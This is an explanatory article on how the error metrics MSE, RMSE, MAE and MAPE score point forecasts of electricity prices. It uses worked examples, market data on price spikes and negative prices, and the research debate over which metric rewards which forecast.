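# Error metrics for point forecasts: MSE, RMSE, MAE and MAPE, and how they behave on electricity prices

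## Electricity prices and the forecasts made of them

An error metric is a formula that combines many forecast errors into one score for comparing forecasting methods. Common metrics include mean squared error, mean absolute error and mean absolute percentage error, and they can rank the same methods differently. These differences are more pronounced for electricity prices than for most data, because electricity prices jump to many times their usual level and often fall to zero or below.

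A *point forecast* is a single predicted number for a future value, without a range or probability. An example is a forecast that wholesale electricity will trade at €80 per megawatt-hour tomorrow between 18:00 and 18:15. The *actual* is the value observed later, here the price at which the market cleared. The *forecast error* is the actual minus the forecast. If the price turns out to be €95, the error is €15, and if it turns out to be −€20, the error is −€100. A positive error means that the forecast was too low.

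Most research on forecasting electricity prices concerns point forecasts. In *Forecasting Electricity Prices*, Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron (2022) put the share of articles about ranges or full probability distributions at no more than 15%.

The *test period* is the stretch of data on which forecasters score a model. The model must not see this data during fitting, because it could then score well by reproducing past prices without being able to forecast future ones. Grivas, Mandrup and Sauri (2026), in *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting*, followed the usual procedure for six European markets. They fitted each model on 731 days of prices, from 2020 and 2021, and forecast all 24 hours of the next day. Then they moved the 731-day window forward by one day, refitted the model and forecast the following day, until they had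 covered the 1,461 days from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025. Their test period includes the 2022 energy crisis, so the same models would probably have had smaller errors in calmer years.

### The day-ahead auction

The price in that work, and in most of the literature, is the *day-ahead price*. An auction held the day before delivery sets a separate price for each delivery period. Generators submit offers to sell, and retailers, large consumers and speculators submit bids to buy, without seeing one another's offers or bids. For each period, the exchange orders the offers from lowest to highest price to form a supply curve, and the bids from highest to lowest to form a demand curve. The price is where the two curves cross. Every successful seller receives that price and every successful buyer pays it, whatever they offered or bid. For example, a wind farm that offered power at €0 earns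 €120 if the curves cross at €120.

Bids for all periods of a day are due at the same time, around noon the day before in most of Europe, and the exchange sets their prices together. So a forecaster cannot use tomorrow morning's price to predict tomorrow evening's, and must forecast the whole day at once. Maciejowska and colleagues put the time between forecast and delivery at 12 to 14 hours for the first period of the day and 36 to 38 hours for the last. The forecaster knows today's prices, which yesterday's auction set, and generally also the grid operators' forecasts of tomorrow's demand and renewable output.

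The European auction had 24 hourly periods a day until the end of September 2025 and has had 96 periods of 15 minutes since then. Grivas and colleagues averaged the four quarter-hour prices within each hour so that their data series stayed consistent across the change, but this smooths away some of the extremes.

### Why prices spike

The supply curve is fairly flat over most of its length and very steep at the end. In an invented market for one delivery period, wind and solar farms offer 30 gigawatts at €0, since they burn no fuel. Coal plants offer the next 15 gigawatts at €90, gas plants the next 10 at €120, and a few old reserve plants the last 2 at €600. If buyers want 50 gigawatts, gas plants set the price at €120. If buyers want 56, which is 12% more, the price is €600, five times as high. The price is also €600 if demand stays at 50 but the wind drops, so that wind and solar farms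 can offer only 24. A small error in a weather forecast can therefore cause a large error in the price forecast.

During a heatwave in Germany in June 2026, air conditioning kept electricity demand high into the evening while solar output faded and there was little wind. The figures come from SMARD, the market data platform of the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. SMARD's *Slight increase in generation and consumption* (2026) gives the highest price of the second quarter as €747.10, on 24 June between 20:45 and 21:00. The quarter's average was €95.21. The demand that wind and solar left for other plants to meet rose above 50 gigawatts on some evenings, which is high, but it had reached about 64 gigawatts in November 2025, when prices were lower. Prices were higher in June because fewer plants were available, as operators tend to do maintenance in summer, and because plants that start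 up for a few evening hours have to earn back the cost of starting and stopping in those hours.

The heatwave also reversed the usual daily price pattern. Between 18 and 30 June, power for delivery from 20:00 to 08:00 cost €174.32 on average, about twice as much as daytime power. Glenn Rickson of S&P Global (2026) reported more summer-evening spikes of this kind, because gas plants must start up quickly to replace solar output at the end of the day.

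Winter spikes have a different cause. On 3 December 2026 the German price reached €994.19 per MWh and averaged €558.05 over the day, the highest daily average since autumn 2022 (Enkhardt, 2026, *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen*). Abendzeitung's *Dunkelflaute und teures Gas treiben Strompreise in die Höhe* (2026) attributed the jump to expensive gas and a *Dunkelflaute*, a spell with little sun or wind.

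Prices this high are rare. The German price exceeded €300 in 86 of 8,736 quarter-hours in the second quarter of 2026 and in 12 of 8,640 in the first, according to SMARD's *Net export of electricity in the first quarter* (2026). Ordinary variation within the day has also grown. Daily price swings in 2025 were about five times those of 2020, according to *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026) by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators.

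### Why prices fall to zero and below

In the invented market above, the price would be zero if buyers wanted only 28 gigawatts, since wind and solar farms could supply all of it. The price can go below zero only if some sellers are willing to pay to keep producing.

Subsidies are one reason producers sell at negative prices. A wind farm that earns a €50 subsidy for each megawatt-hour still makes money at a price of −€20. German grid operators also sell the renewable power they market themselves at any price, down to the auction's floor of −€500. The price hit that floor around 1 May 2026, a public holiday in most of Europe, when demand was low and skies were almost cloudless across the continent.

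Inflexible power plants can also push prices to zero or below. Stopping and restarting a large plant is slow and costly, so its operator may prefer a few hours of losses. Montel's *European Price Sensitive Curtailment Report* (2026) describes a mild April weekday in France when nuclear plants cut their output by about 2 gigawatts at midday to make room for solar power. Nuclear and solar together still exceeded French demand by roughly 8 gigawatts, and the price fell to zero. An agreement that the French energy regulator approved in March 2026 may have made such days more common, because it sets a minimum level of nuclear output to keep the grid stable. In pv magazine's *Negative electricity prices in France hit a new record* (2026), the company Storio Energy suggested that the agreement partly explains the recent reluctance to turn nuclear plants down.

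The EU has little storage to absorb the surplus. Its batteries hold a little over 77 gigawatt-hours, according to Euronews (2026). German solar farms alone generated 31.8 terawatt-hours in the second quarter of 2026, or about 350 gigawatt-hours a day. All the EU's batteries together could have stored less than a quarter of that daily average.

Many of the resulting prices are zero or just below it. Since February 2025, newer German solar plants have received no subsidy when the price is negative, which gives their owners a reason to offer power at zero and switch off below that. Fraunhofer ISE (2026), a German solar research institute, found many hours with prices close to zero in the first half of 2026 and attributed them to this kind of incentive. Germany's negative prices averaged only −€2.22 in July 2026, according to DGS (2026), a German solar energy society. In France, by contrast,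 the number of hours with prices below −€10 rose from 58 in the first half of 2025 to 93 in the first half of 2026.

### How common zero and negative prices are

Published counts of negative-price hours are hard to compare because they cover different months and only some include prices of exactly zero. For Spain in 2025, pv magazine (2026) reported Montel's count of 555 hours below zero. APPA Renovables' *Informe Anual Renovables y Almacenamiento* (2026), a Spanish trade association's report with data from the market operator OMIE, gives 797 hours at or below zero. Presumably most of the 242-hour difference is hours at exactly zero.

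Since the move to quarter-hour prices, counting negative hours also requires a rule for hours in which only some of the four prices are negative. The German grid operators count an hour as negative if its four prices average below zero (Netztransparenz, *Negative spot market price*, 2026), and so does Montel.

The table lists the 2026 counts and their definitions. Spain's first-quarter figure comes from Montel's *Quarterly Review of European Electricity Market Q1 2026* (2026).

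| Market | Months | Prices counted | Hours in 2026 | Same months of 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | January–March | below zero | 397 | 48 | Montel, pv magazine |
| Spain | January–June | below zero | over 600 | about 460 | *European Price Sensitive Curtailment Report* |
| France | January–June | below zero | 413 | 363 | *European Price Sensitive Curtailment Report* |
| France | January–June | zero or below | 474 | 483 | *European Price Sensitive Curtailment Report* |
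| Germany | January–June | below zero | 299 | 389 | *European Price Sensitive Curtailment Report* |
| Germany | January–June | zero or below | 307 | 427 | *European Price Sensitive Curtailment Report* |

In the first half of the year, which has about 4,340 hours, the electricity price was below zero roughly 7% of the time in Germany, 9% to 10% in France, and at least 14% in Spain.

Official data from SMARD confirm the German figures from the company Montel. SMARD lists 172 negative quarter-hours for the first quarter of 2026 and 1,006 for the second, a total of 294.5 hours, compared with Montel's 299. Averaging within the hour would be expected to produce a small difference like this. For the first half of 2025, when prices were still hourly, both sources give 389 hours. Montel computed the French counts by the same method, so they are probably sound too. The Spanish half-year figure is a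 rounder number and deserves a little more caution.

Counts for later months are less complete. DGS reports 76.5 negative hours for Germany in July 2026. For France, the trade-press report *France hits record 800 hours of negative, zero electricity prices* (2026), from the beginning of October, gives a total that includes zero-price hours, so it is comparable with the 474 in the table, not the 413. That would mean more than 320 such hours in the third quarter alone. The total is best treated as provisional because it isn't backed by a regulator's or exchange's count.

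The longer trend is towards more hours with negative prices, though not in every market every year. Germany had 301 such hours in 2023 and 457 in 2024, according to Bundesnetzagentur figures in pv magazine's *Germany records 457 hours of negative electricity prices in 2024* (2025). In 2025, Germany, France and Spain each had more than 500, according to Montel's *European Electricity Market Summary 2025*. The German count then fell in the first half of 2026, while the Spanish count rose.

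The share of negative prices depends on the season at least as much as on the year. In Germany, 2% of quarter-hours had a negative price in the first quarter of 2026 and 11.5% in the second. A test period covering April to June therefore contains about a thousand negative prices, far more than one covering January to March.

### Who uses the forecasts

Generators use price forecasts to decide how much power to offer and whether starting a plant will be profitable. Retailers use them to plan purchases for their customers, some of whom now have tariffs that follow the exchange price directly. Battery operators want to charge when power is cheap and discharge when it is expensive, so the timing of the highs and lows matters more to them than the exact level. Traders look for differences between the day-ahead price and the price in the *intraday market*, where companies adjust their positions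 after the day-ahead auction.

Maciejowska and colleagues cite a rough 2015 estimate by the forecasting researcher Tao Hong that a utility with a yearly peak demand of 5 gigawatts would save about $1.5 million a year by improving its day-ahead demand forecasts by 1%. Hong estimated that adding price forecasts would double the saving. These figures are of little use for working out what a given improvement in price forecasts alone is worth.

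All these users have to choose between models, but there are too many errors to compare one at a time. With 24 forecasts a day, the four-year test period that Grivas and colleagues used gives 35,064 errors per model for a single market, and with 96 a day it would give four times as many. A few of those errors will be hundreds of euros, and most will be far smaller. Any score that combines them into one number determines how much the few large errors count.

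## Computing MSE, RMSE and MAE: units and large errors

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors with their signs ignored. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, and root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of MSE. For n forecasts with errors e₁ to eₙ:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

MSE = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n

RMSE = √MSE

Lower is better for MSE, RMSE and MAE, and zero means that every forecast was exactly right. The error can be calculated as the actual value minus the forecast, as in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006), or as the forecast minus the actual value, as in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026). Both give the same scores because absolute values and squares remove the sign. For the same reason, none of the three metrics shows whether a model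 tends to forecast too high or too low.

MSE and RMSE always rank models in the same order, because a larger number has a larger square root. Choosing MAE instead of RMSE can change the ranking.

### A worked example

The table has six invented hourly prices in €/MWh, including one near zero, one below zero and one spike, with two forecasts of them.

| Hour | Actual | Forecast A | Error of A | Squared error of A | Forecast B | Error of B | Squared error of B |
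|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 78 | 2 | 4 | 94 | −14 | 196 |
| 2 | 120 | 115 | 5 | 25 | 106 | 14 | 196 |
| 3 | 20 | 22 | −2 | 4 | 34 | −14 | 196 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | −4 | 16 | 14.5 | −14 | 196 |
| 5 | −10 | −7 | −3 | 9 | 4 | −14 | 196 |
| 6 | 300 | 240 | 60 | 3,600 | 286 | 14 | 196 |

Forecast A is within €5 in the first five hours and misses the spike by €60. Forecast B is €14 off in every hour.

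For A, the absolute errors add up to 2 + 5 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 60 = 76, so the MAE is 76/6, or €12.7. The squared errors add up to 3,658, so the MSE is 3,658/6, or 609.7, and the RMSE is √609.7, or €24.7. For B, every absolute error is 14 and every squared error is 196, so the MAE is €14, the MSE is 196 and the RMSE is €14.

A has the lower MAE, at 12.7 against 14, but B has the lower RMSE, at 14 against 24.7. The negative price needs no special treatment in either metric, because an error is the difference between two prices, whatever their signs.

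### Why the two metrics disagree

The spike hour accounts for 60 of the 76 euros of A's total absolute error (79%) and 3,600 of the 3,658 in its total squared error (98%). A's RMSE therefore depends almost entirely on how badly A missed that one hour.

MAE counts every euro of error equally, while under squared error each further euro adds more than the one before. An error that grows from €2 to €3 adds 5 to the total squared error, and one that grows from €60 to €61 adds 121. If A had forecast €241 for the spike hour, its total squared error would have been 119 lower. Perfect forecasts in all five other hours would have reduced it by only 58.

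The spike miss at which the two forecasts tie also depends on the metric. A's errors in the five ordinary hours add up to €16, so A has the better MAE if it misses the spike by less than €68. It has the better RMSE only if it misses by less than about €33. Its actual miss is €60, so it has the better MAE but the worse RMSE.

The same reversal appears in an example from Baygin and colleagues, who constructed 100 errors for each of two models. One model was off by 2 every time, and the other was off by 0.5 in 95 cases and by 30 in the remaining five. The second model had a slightly lower MAE, 1.975 against 2, but a much higher RMSE, 6.7 against 2.

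On real electricity prices, MAE and RMSE rank methods the same way more often than these examples suggest. Grivas and colleagues compared six methods for choosing which variables a price regression should use. In all six of their markets, the method with the lowest MAE also had the lowest RMSE. Among the weaker methods, the order of one pair in Spain and one pair in Norway depended on the metric. In Norway, GOCMT had a lower MAE than FarmSelect (€18.6 against €21.1) but a higher RMSE (€34.7 against €33.1), because it was closer on average but made some larger errors.

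The disagreement was more serious in Australia, where prices are far more extreme than in Europe. *Deep Time-Series Models Meet Volatility* (Gani, He and colleagues, 2026) trained nine machine-learning models on half-hourly prices from 2023 and 2024 and tested them on the first half of 2025. In Victoria, the simple linear model DLinear had the lowest RMSE for forecasts 24 hours ahead but the second-highest MAE. Its MAE was 12% higher than that of TimeXer, the model with the lowest MAE, while its RMSE was only about 0.5% lower, at 455.5 Australian dollars against 458.0.

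### How far apart MAE and RMSE can be

The gap between the two metrics has an exact meaning. Brassington (2017), in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, states it as an identity:

MSE = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

The variance of the absolute errors is their average squared distance from their mean, the MAE. For an absolute error a, the squared distance is (a − MAE)² = a² − 2a × MAE + MAE². Averaged over all the errors, the first term becomes the MSE, the second becomes −2 MAE² because the average of a is the MAE, and the third remains MAE². The variance is therefore MSE − MAE², so MSE = MAE² + variance.

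For forecast A, MAE² is 160.4 and the variance of the absolute errors is 449.2, which add up to the MSE of 609.7 apart from rounding. For forecast B, every absolute error is the same, so the variance is zero and RMSE equals MAE.

Brassington suggests plotting models on a graph with MAE on one axis and the standard deviation of the absolute errors on the other. By Pythagoras' theorem, a model's distance from the origin is then its RMSE. Forecast A, with an MAE of 12.7 and a standard deviation of 21.2, would be 24.7 from the origin.

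Since a variance cannot be negative, RMSE is never smaller than MAE. It also has an upper limit. The square of a sum of absolute errors contains every squared error plus products of pairs of errors, none of which is negative. So the sum of the squares is at most the square of the sum. In terms of the metrics, n × MSE is at most (n × MAE)², and dividing by n and taking the root gives:

MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √n × MAE

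RMSE reaches its upper limit when one forecast has all the error. For six forecasts the limit is 2.45 times the MAE, and A's RMSE is 1.95 times its MAE. For the 35,064 hourly forecasts that Grivas and colleagues made for each market, the limit is 187 times the MAE, too high to be of practical use.

### The ratio of RMSE to MAE

Dividing RMSE by MAE shows how much the errors vary in size, whatever the currency. The ratio is 1 if all errors are the same size, and √(π/2), or about 1.25, if they follow a normal distribution centred on zero. *Root mean square error or mean absolute error?* (2022) recommends using the ratio alongside the two metrics.

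The next table gives the MAE and RMSE of Boosting with Multiple Testing, in €/MWh, for the years 2022 to 2025. This method adds variables to a regression one at a time and was one of the two most accurate that Grivas and colleagues compared.

| Market | MAE | RMSE | RMSE / MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 15.5 | 21.8 | 1.41 |
| Germany and Luxembourg | 20.0 | 31.7 | 1.59 |
| Sweden (Stockholm area) | 25.1 | 42.2 | 1.68 |
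| France | 19.9 | 34.1 | 1.71 |
| Norway (Oslo area) | 15.0 | 26.7 | 1.78 |
| Finland | 29.7 | 54.5 | 1.84 |

The ratio of RMSE to MAE is above 1.25 in every market, so large errors are more common than in a normal distribution with the same MAE. The Australian ratios are much higher, between about 5 and 7 for all nine models in all five regions. Prices there reached 17,500 Australian dollars per MWh during the years that Gani and colleagues studied, against averages of 75 to 116. Over a half-year of 8,688 half-hours, one forecast that misses by 16,000 dollars adds only 1.84 dollars to the MAE, but it would produce an RMSE of 172 dollars even if every other forecast were perfect.

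Spikes are not the only cause of a high ratio of RMSE to MAE. If a model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of €10 in a calm half of the test period and €50 in a turbulent half, the ratio for the whole period is about 1.5, although neither half contains errors that are unusually large for that half. Part of the European excess over 1.25 probably comes from mixing the 2022 energy crisis with ordinary years. Computing the ratio separately for each year would show how much.

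A ratio close to 1 does not mean the forecasts are good. Forecast B has a ratio of exactly 1 and is wrong by €14 every time. Brassington points out that both metrics approach the size of a model's bias as the bias grows. A model that always forecasts far too high will therefore have a ratio near 1.

### Units and comparisons between markets

MAE and RMSE are in the units of the data, here €/MWh. MSE is in the square of that unit, so a trader cannot tell directly from an MSE of 609.7 how many euros a forecast is likely to be off by. This is the main reason for taking the root.

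All three scores change when the units change. One euro per megawatt-hour is 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the unit on household bills. In that unit, forecast A's MAE falls from 12.7 to 1.27, its RMSE from 24.7 to 2.47 and its MSE from 609.7 to 6.1. A change of currency multiplies MAE and RMSE by the exchange rate and MSE by the exchange rate squared. Similarly, if a general rise in prices doubled every price and every forecast, MAE and RMSE would double and MSE would quadruple. None of these changes affects the ranking of models on the same prices, because each applies equally to all of them.

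Because MSE, RMSE and MAE depend on the scale of prices, they cannot be used to compare forecasts between markets, or between different years in one market. In the table above, Norway's MAE is a quarter lower than Germany's, but Norwegian prices also moved less from week to week, and the German forecasts were better relative to simply repeating last week's price. The Australian scores are in a different currency and come from a different kind of market, so an MAE of 72 in Victoria cannot be compared with one of 20 in Germany at all.

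Errors also depend on the length of the delivery period, so an MAE for hourly prices is not comparable with one for 15-minute prices, even in the same market and currency. Grivas and colleagues also averaged their 24 hourly forecasts into a forecast of each day's average price. For Germany, this reduced the MAE of the method in the table from €20.0 to €14.3 and its RMSE from €31.7 to €23.9. Averaging lets a forecast that is too high in one hour offset one that is too low in another. It also smooths the prices themselves. In the Queensland data of Gani and colleagues, the highest price was 17,500 dollars at five-minute resolution and 15,631 dollars after averaging to half-hours.

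When scores from several equally long periods or regions are combined, the MAEs can be averaged directly, but the RMSEs cannot. The MSEs should be averaged first and the root taken afterwards. Forecast A has an RMSE of 3.3 over its first three hours and 34.8 over its last three. The average of these is 19.0, but the RMSE over all six hours is 24.7. Gani and colleagues report simple averages of RMSEs across Australian regions. For one of their models, CNN-LSTM, this gives 432 dollars, while averaging the squares first gives 440. The difference is small there, but it grows when some regions have much larger errors than others.

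### The dispute over RMSE as an average error

Researchers in climate science and hydrology have argued for two decades about whether RMSE is a sensible summary of a model's typical error. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, argued that it is not, because RMSE depends on the average size of the errors, how much their sizes vary, and the number of errors, while MAE depends only on the average size. They constructed sets of four errors that all had an MAE of 2 but had RMSEs from 2 to 4. A reader who sees only an RMSE of 4 cannot tell whether the model is off by 4 every time or off by 8 once in four forecasts and otherwise perfect.

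Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017), in *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*, went further and asked scientists to stop reporting RMSE as an average error and to report MAE and the number of errors instead. They worried that policymakers who read RMSE as the average error would think climate models less accurate than they are. Price forecasts are easy to misread in the same way. The forecasts for Germany had an RMSE of €31.7, but they were off by €20 on average.

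In *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, Chai and Draxler (2014) defended RMSE. They replied that the four-error example shows only that RMSE and MAE differ, since one could equally construct sets of errors with the same RMSE and different MAEs. Their main argument is that when errors are normally distributed and unbiased, RMSE estimates their standard deviation, which describes the whole distribution. About two thirds of the errors will be smaller than the RMSE and about 95% smaller than twice the RMSE.

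They tested this with random errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With samples of four, the RMSE ranged from 0.65 to 1.48. With 100 or more errors it stayed within about 5% of the true value, and with 100,000 it was 1.00 in every sample. So RMSE does not automatically grow with the number of errors, although its upper limit does. Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura still have a point about longer periods, which are more likely to include outliers. This matters for electricity prices, because a test period that ends before a week of spikes will have a much lower RMSE than one that ends after it.

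Two of Chai and Draxler's other arguments are harder to apply to electricity prices. They suggest that removing outliers several orders of magnitude larger than the other errors may be justifiable, especially in small samples. In their field an extreme value may be a faulty measurement, but a price spike is a price that buyers paid. They also write that RMSE usually reveals differences between models better than MAE does. In New South Wales, Gani and colleagues found the reverse. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, their nine models had MAEs from 82 to 103 dollars, a gap of 25%, but RMSEs from 512 to 524 dollars, a gap of about 2%. Presumably all the models missed the same few spikes, and those misses made up most of every model's RMSE.

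Chai and Draxler recommended using several metrics and did not claim that RMSE is better in general. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that neither is inherently better, because the right metric depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the probability density of an error e is proportional to exp(−e²/2σ²). Multiplying these terms for all the errors adds their exponents, so the result depends on the sum of squared errors, and the model with the lowest MSE makes the observed data most probable. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and thicker tails than the normal, and its corresponding term is exp(−|e|/b), where b sets the width. Multiplying these terms gives a sum of absolute errors in the exponent, so the model with the lowest MAE makes the data most probable.

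According to Hodson, statisticians settled the choice between squared and absolute error long ago, but the debate has resurfaced several times since the 18th century. In 1920 Ronald Fisher showed that squared error is theoretically optimal for normal errors. He let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often works better in practice, because real observations usually include some outliers.

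Neither the normal nor the Laplace distribution seems to fit electricity price errors well. Laplace errors have an RMSE/MAE ratio of √2, or 1.41. The ratio for Spain matches that, but the ratios for the other five European markets are higher and Australia's is far higher. For such cases, Hodson recommends other tools. One is a more robust metric, such as the median absolute error, but in the six-price example that would be €3.5 for A and €14 for B, which ignores the spike completely. Another is to transform the data so that the errors become closer to normal. Grivas and colleagues transform prices before fitting their models, using the inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses spikes and, unlike a logarithm, accepts zero and negative prices. But they convert the forecasts back to euros before scoring them, so their MAE and RMSE still reflect the spikes in full.

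Hodson also warns against routinely reporting both RMSE and MAE and leaving the reader to choose. He argues that if the errors clearly fit one distribution, the second metric is unnecessary and may confuse. Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting both, with a plot of the errors. Their advice seems better for electricity prices, because the errors fit neither distribution clearly and a reader needs both metrics to calculate their ratio.

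## What forecast each metric rewards

Metrics score errors differently, so the best forecast depends on the metric. This is true even for a forecaster who knows the probability of every possible price, because a point forecast must be a single number.

Suppose the price for one delivery period will be €10 with probability 0.3, €60 with probability 0.5 and €400 with probability 0.2. These outcomes and their probabilities form a *predictive distribution*. A forecast's expected score is the average of its scores under the three outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a forecast of €60 has an expected absolute error of 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 340 = €83. If the same situation came up many times and the forecast was €60 each time, the MAE would settle near €83.

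Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each absolute error by the absolute value of the actual price, then averages the results. A forecast of €60 is 500% off if the price turns out to be €10, but 85% off if it is €400.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 31,670 | €103.0 | 61% |
| €60 | 23,870 | €83.0 | 167% |
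| €113 | 21,061 | €114.8 | 368% |

The best forecast is €113 under MSE, €60 under MAE and €10 under MAPE, as the next three derivations show.

### Squared error and the mean

Let Y be the unknown price, μ its mean and x the forecast. The error Y − x is the sum of Y − μ and μ − x, and its square is

(Y − x)² = (Y − μ)² + 2(Y − μ)(μ − x) + (μ − x)²

Averaged over all outcomes, the middle term disappears, because Y − μ is zero on average. The first term becomes the variance of the price. So

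expected squared error = variance of the price + (μ − x)²

The forecaster cannot change the variance, and the second term is zero only when the forecast equals the mean, which here is 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 400 = €113. The same forecast minimizes RMSE.

The price will usually be far below the €113 forecast and sometimes far above it, but never €113 itself. The forecast is the mean of these outcomes, and it would rise to €833 if the possible spike were €4,000 instead of €400.

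### Absolute error and the median

Raising the forecast by €1 adds €1 to the absolute error if the price is at or below the old forecast, and subtracts €1 if the price is higher. Between €10 and €60, each €1 increase in the forecast adds €1 with probability 0.3 and subtracts €1 with probability 0.7, so the expected error falls by 40 cents. Above €60, those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the expected error rises by 60 cents for each €1 increase.

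Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it. The best forecast is the median, the point with no more than half of the probability on either side. The size of the spike doesn't affect the median, which would stay at €60 even with a spike of €4,000. Dividing MAE by a fixed number, such as the average price in the test period, doesn't change the best forecast either.

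### Percentage error and a reweighted median

Under MAPE, a one-euro change in the forecast matters more when the price is low. It changes the percentage error by 10 points if the price is €10, by 1.7 points if it is €60 and by 0.25 points if it is €400. If these prices have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, raising the forecast from €10 to €11 adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 points to the expected error and removes only 0.5 × 1.7 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.9 points. Any forecast above €10 has a higher expected error than €10. So does any forecast below €10, because it is further from all three prices.

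The absolute percentage error is the absolute error divided by the actual price y. Its expected value is therefore the expected absolute error with each probability multiplied by 1/y, and the best forecast is the median of this reweighted distribution. In the example, the weights are 0.3/10, 0.5/60 and 0.2/400, or 77%, 21% and 1% of their total. The best forecast is €10 because that price has more than half of the weight. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls this point the median of order −1 and proves the result for any distribution of positive values in which the weights have a finite total. Zero and negative prices need separate treatment.

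In this example, €10 remains the best forecast under MAPE until the probability of a €10 price drops below about 11%, if the other two prices keep their relative odds. At that point the price has about an 89% chance of being at least six times the forecast.

The textbook chapter *Error measures*, by Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, uses a fair die to show how MAPE favors low forecasts. The average roll is 3.5, and always forecasting 3.5 gives a long-run MAPE of 71%. Forecasting 3 gives 61% and forecasting 2 gives 52%. This happens because a forecast that is too low, but not negative, can be at most 100% off, while the percentage error of one that is too high has no limit. For example, a forecast of 3.5 is 250% off when the die shows a one.

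*What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed, as a continuous example. The distribution's mean is about 4.5, its median about 2.5 and its best forecast under MAPE about 1. For any lognormal distribution whose logarithms have standard deviation σ, the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, and the best forecast under MAPE is exp(−σ²) times the median. With a moderate σ of 0.5, the mean is 13% above the median and the best MAPE forecast is 22% below it.

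### Naming the metric or the target in advance

Forecasters are often told only to give their best prediction. Gneiting shows how this can go wrong by simulating a very volatile asset. Each day's value is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero and a variance that changes daily. A "statistician" knows the variance and forecasts each day's true mean, while a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05.

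Over 100,000 days the statistician had the lower MSE, at 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower MAE, at 0.96 against 0.97, and a MAPE about one-eighteenth as large. The statistician had the higher MAE because the statistician forecast the mean, while the median minimizes MAE. The median was only 0.455 times the mean, and forecasting it every day would have given an MAE of 0.86. No forecast was best under MAPE, because values near zero were so common that a smaller positive forecast always scored better. A forecast of practically zero had a MAPE of 100%, far lower than the pessimist's.

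Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast must first either announce the metric, so that forecasters can work out the best number for it, or name a target, such as the mean or the median. If they name a target, they must score the forecasts with a metric that is *consistent* for it. A metric is consistent for a target if, whatever the predictive distribution, no forecast has a lower expected score than the target itself. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median.

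Gneiting cites a 1971 result by Leonard Savage that squared error is the only metric, apart from constant multiples, that is consistent for the mean and depends on the forecast error alone. Other metrics are consistent for the mean, but they depend on more than the error. An electricity forecaster who wants the mean therefore cannot reduce the influence of spikes by using a milder penalty on the errors in euros, because any such penalty has a different best forecast. Some targets have no consistent metric. One is the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases, which financial risk managers often use.

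Gneiting accepts the common advice to report several metrics only if all of them are consistent for the same target. A contest that scores on both MAE and RMSE should therefore let participants submit a separate forecast for each.

In *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), which discusses the M4 competition, a large forecasting contest, Stephan Kolassa describes a point forecast as a one-number summary of a predictive distribution and explains that each metric has its own best summary. One forecast therefore cannot generally be best under every metric, however good the model. MSE and MAE share a best forecast when the distribution is symmetric, because its mean and median coincide, but the best forecast under MAPE is usually lower even then.

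The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example with two independent, right-skewed series, each with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.68. The two medians add up to 3.36, but the median of the total is 3.67. The gap is much larger for MAPE, where the best forecasts of the two series add up to 1.39 and the best forecast of the total is 2.67. Similarly, the average of 24 hourly price forecasts that are each best under MAE is generally not the best forecast of the daily average under MAE. The gap is probably smaller for electricity than for independent series, because prices in neighbouring hours tend to move together. When the two series in the example have a correlation of 0.78, the median of the total falls to 3.42.

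### How much a mismatch costs

A model fitted by minimising squared errors on past data estimates the mean, and one fitted by minimising absolute errors estimates the median. If the evaluation metric rewards a different statistic from the one the model estimates, the model and the metric are mismatched.

In the three-price example, forecasting the median when the metric is RMSE raises the expected score by about 6%, from 145 to 154, while forecasting the mean when the metric is MAE raises it by 38%, from 83 to 115. The distribution in this example is very skewed, and the difference between the two increases shrinks as the distribution becomes more symmetric.

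*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (Koutsandreas et al., 2022) compared the average ranks of forecasting methods under many metrics in a large empirical study. The ranks differed little, especially between metrics of the same family, such as percentage errors. Fitting a model with one loss and scoring it with another also did little harm to its accuracy. An earlier article, *Forecasting and loss functions*, argued that matching the two losses is impractical because people use the same forecast for many purposes, and that there was little evidence that matching them would change the results of forecasting contests.

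These findings are good evidence that a method clearly better than its rivals will usually rank first under any reasonable metric. They are weaker evidence about comparisons between methods of similar accuracy in a single market with frequent spikes. Averaging ranks over many series hides how much a method gains or loses on any one of them, and ranks do not change when every method misses the target by a similar margin.

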